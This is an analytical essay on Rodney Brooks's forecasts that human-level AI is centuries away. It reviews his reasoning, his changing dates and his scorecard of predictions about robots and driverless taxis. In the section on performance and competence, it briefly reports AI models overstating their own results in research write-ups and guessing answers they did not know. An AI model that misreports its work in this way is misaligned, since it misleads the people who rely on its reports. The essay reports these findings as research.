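# Rodney Brooks's argument that human-level AI is centuries away

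## What has Brooks claimed about human-level AI, and when?

Rodney Brooks is an Australian roboticist who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a decade and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Since at least 2014 he has argued that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of things a person can do, is very far off. Many people in the field call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). At different times Brooks has said it is "centuries" away or given the year as 2200 or 2300, and he concludes that fear of hostile machines is premature.

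Brooks's writing on the subject mixes three separate claims: that new technology spreads slowly, that human-level AI is centuries off, and that worrying about it now is a mistake. Technology could spread slowly even if human-level AI arrived next year, and a distant arrival date would not by itself settle whether anyone should worry.

### The robots behind the view

Brooks grew up in Adelaide and went to Stanford in 1977, where he earned a doctorate in computer vision. By his count, there were three mobile robots in the world at the time. He joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and stayed for 26 years, according to Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

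Robots of that period worked in stages. A camera took a picture, a program turned it into an internal model of the surroundings, a planning program searched the model for moves that would reach the goal, and the motors carried them out. The Cart, a robot that Hans Moravec ran at Stanford in the late 1970s, needed about 15 minutes to travel one metre, and moving shadows caused it to make mistakes. The more serious problem was that a robot could not measure exactly how far it had rolled or turned, so its model drifted away from the real room. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks writes that he spent years trying to estimate that drift and feed the estimate to his planning programs, and got more and more bogged down in the mathematics.

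Insects changed Brooks's mind, because with perhaps a hundred thousand neurons they outperformed every robot he knew of. He reasoned that evolution could hardly have started by putting a three-dimensional model of the world inside an animal, and must have begun with simple links from perception to action. He followed the same plan in the "subsumption architecture", a design he wrote up in 1985 that grew into behaviour-based robotics. Many small programs, called behaviours, run at once. Each reads a small part of the sensor data and outputs a simple action. When these actions conflict, a rough rule picks between them, and the robot's physical interaction with its surroundings settles the rest, as it moves, bumps into whatever is there, senses the bump and reacts within milliseconds. It needs no detailed internal map because it can sense the world directly. Both referees advised the journal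 against publishing the paper, but the editor printed it anyway.

The idea did very well commercially. Brooks, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner built iRobot, which launched the Roomba in 2002 and also sold the US military thousands of robots for handling roadside bombs. Ford notes that in 2008 Brooks co-founded Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed Baxter robot worked beside people in factories. His current company, Robust.AI, makes robots that assist warehouse workers. The Roomba shows what behaviours can do and where their limits are. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise falls below a set level. But it treats a person as one more obstacle, and Brooks wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay Robohub carried in 2014, that it does not know that houses exist.

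This career left Brooks with a firm opinion about what makes intelligence difficult. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, published in August 2017, he argued that most AI gets by because a person stands between the program and the world and fills in what the program lacks. A search engine can offer ten results and let the user pick the good one, but a robot facing a staircase or an odd door handle has no such helper. So Brooks treats embodiment, having a body whose forces and motions are part of how a machine senses and acts, as a central part of the problem. His favourite example is hands. He pointed out to Ford that a person holding a cheap plastic grabber toy can do manipulation that no robot can, so robots need more than a better gripper. He guessed that assembling some IKEA furniture had taken him 200 different dexterous operations; with a few months' work in a very restricted setting, his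 state-of-the-art robots might manage a coarse version of one. His view had not softened by February 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted him in *Fortune* calling the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

All of this is good evidence that physical skill is hard to engineer. But experience with vacuum cleaners and robot arms does not show whether reasoning or scientific work also needs a body.

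### What he means by human-level AI

Brooks's definition of AGI has the same emphasis on bodies and surroundings. In his essay on the "seven deadly sins" of AI prediction, Brooks (2017) described AGI as the project of building "autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world", and complained that researchers were getting no closer to an independent entity "with an ongoing existence". He told Ford that a machine equivalent to a human would know that today is a different day from yesterday, remember its experiences and make gradual progress towards long-term goals. He said that every AI program of 2018 was "an idiot savant living in a sea of now". AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go two years earlier, did not know what a game was or that humans existed.

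That is a demanding standard. If a system could do any office job on request but had no continuing life of its own between requests, someone who defines human-level AI by the tasks it can do might well count it, but Brooks would not. Some of the difference between his dates and other people's may therefore come from the definition rather than from disagreement about how fast the technology will move.

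Brooks has never said that human-level AI is impossible. In the 2017 essay he wrote that "of course this is possible in principle", and that he would not have gone into the field otherwise. He questions whether humans are clever enough to build it. He likes a story from Patrick Winston, with whom he taught MIT's introductory AI course. Winston told students that he had once kept a pet raccoon that was dexterous and good at getting out of its cage, but that he had never expected it to build another raccoon. Brooks suggests that AI researchers may be similarly unable to build an intelligence like their own. He does not quite predict this, and in July 2018 he wrote that he tended to believe the problem was "just really hard". The difference matters for reading his dates, because if humans were not clever enough, the correct forecast would be "never" rather than 2200.

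### The dates, in order

The 2014 essay, first published on Rethink Robotics' website, is the earliest of Brooks's statements considered here. Several prominent people in technology had been warning about malevolent AI, and Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing it "anytime in the next few hundred years". This forecast concerns malevolent AI, not human-level AI as such. He had in mind a machine with its own intentions, hands more capable than human ones, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He thought building one would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries". He added that "if we are spectacularly lucky" the following 30 years might bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

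In the same essay, Brooks cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. They found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions, and a strong tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That seems to apply to his own forecast of "centuries" as well, which weakens it a little.

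Brooks was more cautious about numbers in his 2017 essays. In August he predicted only that no AI system would have any internal understanding of what benevolent or malevolent means during "the next few decades". His "seven deadly sins" essay, about seven habits of thought that mislead forecasters, appeared on his blog in September and in a version for *MIT Technology Review* in October. In the blog text he gives no year for AGI, writing only that we are "far, far further away" from understanding how to build it than many pundits think. He also jokes there that people who hope to upload their minds into a brain simulation should try to hold off dying for "another couple of centuries", but he does not give that as a date for human-level AI.

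In July 2018, Brooks again gave rough estimates. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* opens with the guess that human-level AI will take "a hundred years, or more". A few paragraphs later, he raises this to perhaps two hundred, five hundred, or more, and he ends up at "hundreds of years".

Ford conducted his interviews that same year, between February and August, and asked each subject for the year by which "human-level AI might be achieved, with a 50 percent probability". Brooks replied, "My guess on that is the year 2200, but it's just a guess." Taken literally, this leaves a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives before 2200, and Brooks did not say how that chance was spread over the years. Axios kept this uncertainty in *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), which reported that humanlike intelligence "may arrive by 2200". In the same article,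 Brooks dismissed as "Nonsense" the forecast by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. Brooks said that machines would be about as smart as a mouse by that year.

Kurzweil and Brooks were the only two who let Ford print their guesses under their names, and they turned out to be the two ends of the range. Five of the 23 declined to guess at all. The 18 guesses were:

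| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Number of guesses |
|---|---|
| 2029 (Kurzweil) | 1 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 3 |
| 2068 | 3 |
| 2080 to 2098 | 4 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168 | 2 |
| 2188 | 1 |
| 2200 (Brooks) | 1 |

The mean of the 18 answers to Ford's survey is 2099. Without Brooks it would be about six years earlier, so his extreme answer did not cause the group's pessimism. Ford called the survey very informal and noted that most other surveys, usually with many more participants, had clustered between 2040 and 2050. He also did not specify a test for human-level AI, so the 18 people may have been predicting different things.

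Brooks was less of an outlier in Ford's list than he later suggested. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post apparently written in 2020, judging by its contents, he wrote that in such surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person. That may have been true of other surveys, but in Ford's list he predicted a wait of 182 years and the next longest was 170.

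The year 2300 comes from a blog post of May 2019, *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Looking back at Ford's survey, Brooks wrote, "In retrospect I wish I had said 2300", and said he had already been using that year in recent talks. The post gives no reason for choosing 2300 over 2200. Its main argument, based on the slow arrival of driverless cars, would only put human-level AI somewhere after the middle of this century. Brooks also attached no probability to the new date. Both years fall within the range of one to five hundred years he had given the summer before, so the change looks more like added emphasis than a new calculation.

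By 2020 Brooks had moved away from naming a year. In a post that year, he compared deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and has driven most AI progress since 2012, to the aeroplane, and placed human-level intelligence on the Moon. A century of better aeroplanes would not reach it; someone has to invent the rocket. He wrote of how long that would take, "We just do not know". Unlike the claims about 2200 and 2300, this analogy rules out deep learning as a route for a hundred years but leaves the date of human-level AI open.

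### Since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought large language models (LLMs), deep-learning systems that learn from very large amounts of text, to a mass public. No new date from Brooks for human-level AI has turned up from the years since then. In a long 2025 interview, Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he called LLMs' ability to generate language "astonishing" and also described them as "sophisticated autocomplete". He expected people to stay in the loop and most jobs to change without disappearing, but gave no year for a machine that matches a person. The five ten-year forecasts in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, run to January 2036 and cover quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and LLMs, but not human-level AI. It would therefore be wrong to present 2300, his estimate from 2019, as his current one.

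Brooks comes closest to stating a current position in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 post in which he reviewed those forecasts and kept three relevant ones. He predicts that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse will come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He also predicts that a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or an understanding of humans like a six-year-old's, will not come in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

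A human-level machine in Brooks's sense would surely have to understand people at least as well as a six-year-old does, so the last of those forecasts implies no human-level AI before 2050. That claim is much weaker than "centuries", and people alive today will be able to check it. Many of the researchers Ford interviewed would have agreed with it, since 14 of the 18 gave a year later than 2050 for even odds of human-level AI.

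## Why does he expect it to take so long, and do the reasons hold?

Brooks set out most of his reasons in the 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins". He argues that forecasters overestimate new technology in the short run, treat future AI as magic with no limits, assume that a machine good at one task has the wider abilities of a person who can do it, and let words such as "learning" mislead them. They also expect exponential growth to continue, imagine one invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as in Hollywood films, and think new technology spreads much faster than it does.

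These are criticisms of other people's arguments. If they are right, a forecast of 2029 may rest on bad reasoning, but that does not make 2200 correct. Brooks bases the first sin, for example, on the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The US military began putting the satellites in orbit in 1978 to guide bombs, nearly cancelled the programme several times and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Now GPS helps to keep the electrical grid running. Brooks thought that people were probably underestimating AI's long-term effects too, but he wrote that the question was how long the long term is, which can't be worked out from Amara's saying.

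The magic and Hollywood sins mostly concern how dangerous AI would be. The other sins are more relevant to when human-level AI will arrive, as are two arguments he made elsewhere, one about driverless cars and one about how slowly research moves.

### Performance and competence

People constantly judge each other's abilities from small samples, but Brooks argued that this habit fails with machines. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you clear directions in your own language, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay on the bus as well. In 2017 an image-labelling program could correctly label a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who said the same thing could also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The program could not answer any of these questions, because all it could do was label images.

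Current models can answer all of them, so the Frisbee example no longer describes something AI lacks. Another of Brooks's 2017 examples is even more out of date. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in November in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that a freely downloadable model called GLM 5.3 had broken into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed, which is far beyond what a first-month student could do.

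Brooks's warning about generalising from one skill to another has held up better. AI made remarkable progress in mathematics in autumn 2026. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. In early November a startup's research system, running an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

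Epoch AI's results suggest that a model's record in mathematics is not a safe guide to how well it will do machine learning research, although you would expect a human mathematician with that record to do well after some study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

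Broad knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it would be wrong. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of them instead of declining. But in October the firm had measured only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so frequent guessing does not seem to be an unavoidable result of deep learning.

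The Epoch experiment used a single human method for comparison, and most human researchers would probably also fail to reinvent a successful published technique. Everyday work may be a fairer test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores exceed performance on real work partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

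All of this should make people hesitate before concluding that a machine that proves theorems can do everything else a mathematician can. But it is weak evidence that human-level AI is centuries away, because some of the gaps are closing quickly. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (23 October 2026) that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

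The sin Brooks calls "suitcase words" is the same error in language. The term comes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who used it for words that carry many meanings. "Learning" is one, since learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune. Brooks complained that people who hear "machine learning" picture a human absorbing a new subject. In 2017 engineers had to prepare special data and a custom program structure for each new problem. That is much less true of LLMs, since one model can now do many kinds of work without being rebuilt. The argument over words continues. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. She may well be right, but a proof can be correct whatever we call the process that produced it, so this dispute is little help in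 predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Exponential growth

Brooks calls the assumption that exponential growth will continue "exponentialism." His best example comes from his time running a large MIT laboratory, when he used the iPod to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. For about $400, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, 20 in 2004, 40 in 2005, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Ten more yearly doublings would have given 160 × 2¹⁰, or about 160,000 gigabytes, by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year had 256 gigabytes, and the iPod with the most had 128, less than in 2007. Once people could carry all their music, they stopped paying for more space.

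Brooks had been keen on exponential curves himself. MIT Technology Review lists a November 2004 article by him, *The Other Exponentials*, with a summary line about the many technologies that were improving at mind-boggling speed.

He gives three reasons why an exponential trend can fail: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential. The first two do not seem to have stopped AI yet. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. As for customers, Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Either trend could still end abruptly, as the growth in iPod storage did. But iPod owners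 only needed enough storage for their music, and it is harder to say how much useful intellectual work would be enough.

In 2017 Brooks put AI under his third reason. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had predicted its success, and he called it "an isolated event". He wrote that there might be others, but that no law governed how often they would come. He was right that AI has no equivalent of the physical process behind Moore's law, in which engineers could keep halving the electrical charge that represents a yes or a no. But "isolated" was a poor description, because the same family of methods went on to produce LLMs and the mathematics described above. Bogaart and colleagues also noted that Claude Fable 5.2's record score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

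There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous rate, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

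The uncertainty is large. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

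Brooks's warning does apply to some of the people who have used these figures. Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. That is a big conclusion to draw from an uncertain measurement at a single company. Still, doubt that a trend will continue to 2027 is a reason to widen the range of dates, not to move the forecast to 2200.

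### The argument from driverless cars

Brooks's best-supported point is that equipment gets replaced slowly. In 2017 the US Air Force expected to keep flying B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. Factories still depended on controllers of a type introduced in 1968, and even Tesla was hiring technicians to work on them. Brooks expected driverless cars to take decades for similar reasons.

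In May 2019 he turned this into an argument about human-level AI, which he said should be able to drive a car, since people can. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then ran the startup Aurora, had said that driverless cars would slowly join the traffic over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that human-level AI must be at least that far away. When readers suggested that special roads could speed things up, he replied that this was beside the point, because a human-level AI needs all the abilities that driving requires, as well as others, and so cannot be complete before those abilities are.

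The logic is valid, but it gives only a lower bound. Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2049 to 2069, more than 230 years before the 2300 that Brooks gave in the same post. He also used the argument to call the experts in Ford's survey "wildly optimistic" on average, but their average answer was 2099, 30 years after even the later bound. A bound of 2049 rules out only 4 of the 18 guesses, and 2069 rules out 7. To argue for a later date, Brooks needs his additional claim that driving is a "very low" bound on human-level intelligence. That claim is plausible, but he does not say how many years it adds.

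The bound itself is also shaky, because Urmson may have been estimating something else. A reader of the post quoted an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson was clearly putting "level 5" driving, in which a car can go anywhere at any time without human help, 30 to 50 years away. The reader's interpretation seems closer to Urmson's words. If it is right, Urmson was estimating how long driverless cars would take to spread, and Brooks used that as an estimate of how long AI would take to become able to drive, which is a separate question. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although people can still step in remotely.

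Borrowing Urmson's date raises a further problem. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, for example, it could drive, and Urmson's forecast for level 5 would be wrong. So anyone with good evidence for early human-level AI also has evidence against a late date for driving. Brooks's argument works only if we are more confident in the driving forecast than in that evidence.

Even a valid lower limit on how long human-level AI will take would apply only to AI that matches people at everything. A system could be much better than people at mathematics, programming and perhaps AI research for decades and still be unable to drive on an unfamiliar road in the snow. The date when AI can do that too may not matter much to someone interested in how it will change science or office work.

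### Slow research

Brooks made his most direct case for "hundreds of years" in July 2018, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, where he compared human-level AI with other hard problems. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them 99 years later. People had been saying for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to work out. Settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, required "Just thinking", yet nobody in theoretical computer science would guess when someone might do it. Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder than detecting gravitational waves, controlling fusion or even working out chemistry.

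Brooks's comparisons are weaker than they look, because only one of the four, chemistry, clearly took centuries. Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956, so if human-level AI took as long as detecting gravitational waves did, it would arrive in 2055. Brooks has since become much more hopeful about fusion, writing in November 2026 that practical fusion power looked more and more likely within ten to twenty years. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026), but complexity theorists now disagree about how near a proof is. After a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow still does not expect to see one in his lifetime, as he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*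 (2026).

Brooks also chose problems that had taken a long time. He could have chosen Go. One of his readers recalled that in 2014 experts had thought a winning program was at least ten years away, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. His list shows that some problems take a century, but not whether human-level AI is one of them.

In the same essay, Brooks accepted that his research plan might soon look dated, but he was fairly confident that none of "the hot topics of today" would be the cause. Neural networks were a hot topic in 2018, and they have driven much of the progress since.

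His argument about funding is better. In 2017 a reader asked whether the huge growth in AI funding would speed up progress, as in the Space Race. Brooks answered that most of the new money was going to companies trying to exploit deep learning, which he considered only a very small part of what AGI would need. He added that the money might even slow the field by drawing people away from whatever comes next. If deep learning stalls, that diversion could lengthen the delay. But this depends on deep learning being as small a part of AGI as he thought, and he has since become less definite about its limits.

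On 1 August 2026 he returned to the pace of research. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | How long Brooks says it takes |
|---|---|
| Turning a new research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | Can build within a year or so |
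| Deploying finished technology at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale |

Only the first row is about when human-level AI might exist. The last two are about how quickly it would spread and what it would change. AI could match people in a laboratory long before it reshaped the economy.

His main example of slow research is neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, a dominant version emerged in 1960, and deep networks took over image labelling in 2012. LLMs followed about a decade later. Brooks counts sixty years of research, during which people declared the approach dead many times.

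If human-level AI needs another idea as difficult as this one, and somebody has it today, 60 years of development would end in 2086. For development to last until 2200, the field would need about three such ideas, developed one after another, or nearly nine if each took 20 years. That could happen, but Brooks has not argued that the missing ideas must come one after another, or that none of them is already decades into its development. In his January 2018 predictions, he expected a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge by 2027, only 15 years after 2012.

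Brooks concedes more in his latest essay on the subject, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published on 8 November 2026, which compares today's AI methods with steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines at scale in 1712. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient design let them power factories, and by about 1838 they could drive cargo ships across oceans at a profit. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and still generates much of our electricity. But around 1900 steam stopped being the source of new inventions, because it was the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets. Brooks writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have had "success after success", and that they too may stop leading to new inventions. He says "We do not know" when that might happen or how far these methods can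 go.

This is a sensible claim, and a noticeably weaker one than his aeroplane analogy of 2020. Steam is a less pessimistic comparison because major innovations in it continued for nearly two hundred years. Transport also kept improving after steam fell behind, because petrol and electric cars had appeared at the same time as steam cars. So even if neural networks stop improving, a successor might already exist.

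"We do not know" is hard to reconcile with a forecast of centuries. If nobody knows how far current methods can go, there must be some chance that they reach human-level AI within a few decades, perhaps with one or two additions. His even-odds guess of 2200 is compatible with that. But to say that human-level AI *is* centuries away, he would need a reason to think both that neural networks will fall well short and that whatever replaces them will take a very long time. The November essay does not give one. Its general rule is that new technologies take "decades of sustained efforts" to become practical.

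## How have his dated predictions held up?

On 1 January 2018, Brooks put dates on his forecasts so that others could check them. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) contains 43 entries in three tables, one each on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. Brooks promised to review the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050.

He used three labels. NET ("no earlier than") means something will not happen before the year he gives, BY means it will have happened by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. A few entries have both a NET and a BY date, forming a window. A year later, Brooks (2019) set out his scoring rules in *predictions scorecard*. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

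In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In July 2026 he retired the tables and settled seven entries ahead of their dates because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt. Nineteen entries remain open, none with a date before 2030.

One of those seven predictions was wrong. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that sell them have paused their flights. He first lists this among the predictions that events had proved correct, then admits a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

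### What counts as being right

Of the 43 entries, 33 have only NET dates or the label NIML. These predictions fail only if the event happens too soon, so Brooks is still right if it happens decades later or never. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News made this complaint in a discussion of his *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), pointing out that "flying cars no earlier than 2025" would count as correct even if they arrived in 2060.

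Another commenter replied that the forecasts make sense as answers to what company leaders were promising at the time, since "not before 2025" is a bold forecast if everyone else says 2020. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. He also did well on electric cars. In 2018 he wrote that they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which offended some people, and in 2025 the share was under 8.5%.

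Brooks himself has raised the problem with NET dates. He had predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) noted that nobody was working on either and asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that they would not happen soon. He changed the verdict on the lanes to "too optimistic". He often counts lateness against himself, which partly explains why he calls himself an optimist despite having so few failed predictions.

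The tables also leave out some rapid developments. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks wrote them and 582 times by January 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year for eight years. He says he did not foresee this growth. It is an important exception to his argument that complex technology spreads slowly, but it did not affect his score because he had made no forecast about it.

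### Driverless taxis

Three of his entries are about how far driverless taxis would spread:

| Forecast | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Service in 10 major US cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | NET 2025 | Right: Waymo was in three cities at the start of 2025, without the dual use |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Brooks settled it early as right |
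| Service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Disputed |

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was operating in five cities by the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026. Brooks cites an estimate that it had about 1,800 cars in those five cities in August 2025, including 800 in San Francisco. According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents, and Brooks blames its cars for an hours-long traffic jam across the north of San Francisco on 4 July, as crowds went to see the fireworks.

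In January 2025 Brooks introduced a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take much longer but are not quite what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo's San Francisco service. He accepted that, eight years early, it "looks and feels like" the service he had forecast for 2032, but he did not mark himself wrong, because people help the cars.

Brooks counts three groups of people who help Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Waymo does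 not publish how often its cars need help. Brooks reports a belief that they need it every few miles, while one Hacker News commenter had heard that they go more than 100 miles between requests.

Brooks had already written in January 2019 that "driverless" meant no human in the car "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this strict meaning to rescue this forecast. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, because the cars had remote overseers. But telling a stuck car to ignore a broken light is much less than operating it, and he concedes that it is not the same as a driver taking the wheel.

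Brooks has two better defences, both from his original 2018 post. First, he specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house. Second, he said his car milestones meant "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. By his figure, Waymo's revenue was about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but revenue alone does not show whether the company is profitable.

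I think these defences make the forecast correct only on a literal reading. Someone who read "no earlier than 2032" in 2018 would not have expected the public to be hailing empty cars all over San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has also applied his definition inconsistently. In July 2026 he relaxed it for the 50-city forecast, so that services with remote helpers would count. That carried little risk, since Waymo would have had to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year to prove him wrong. If he relaxed it for the 2032 forecast too, he could defend that forecast only by citing the drop-off points or the profits.

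Brooks says he has never changed the dates in his tables, but one has changed. Through the 2021 review, the tables listed the first driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points as arriving no earlier than 2022. Since the 2022 review, they have given the date as no earlier than 2021. The change looks like a copying error, and it does not affect his verdict.

### Robots

Brooks has the most experience in robotics, and his forecasts there have done best:

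| Forecast | Date | Position in July 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open, with very slow progress on hands with jointed fingers |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right, settled early |
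| A robot that carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; deployment settled early as right |

Brooks would rather have been wrong about these predictions. He had hoped that governments and companies would foresee the shortage of care workers and pay for the basic research, but he now expects robots for elder care to take much longer than he predicted. Home robots such as Amazon's Astro can map a house well but still cannot climb even a single step.

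Many companies hope to solve all these problems at once with humanoid robots that learn manual skills from examples. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that these companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching their robots the wrong thing.

Brooks says companies building humanoid robots are training them on the wrong data, because it is mostly video. Figure plans to teach its robots from everyday footage of people, and Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. Video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches, and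 takes about four times as long.

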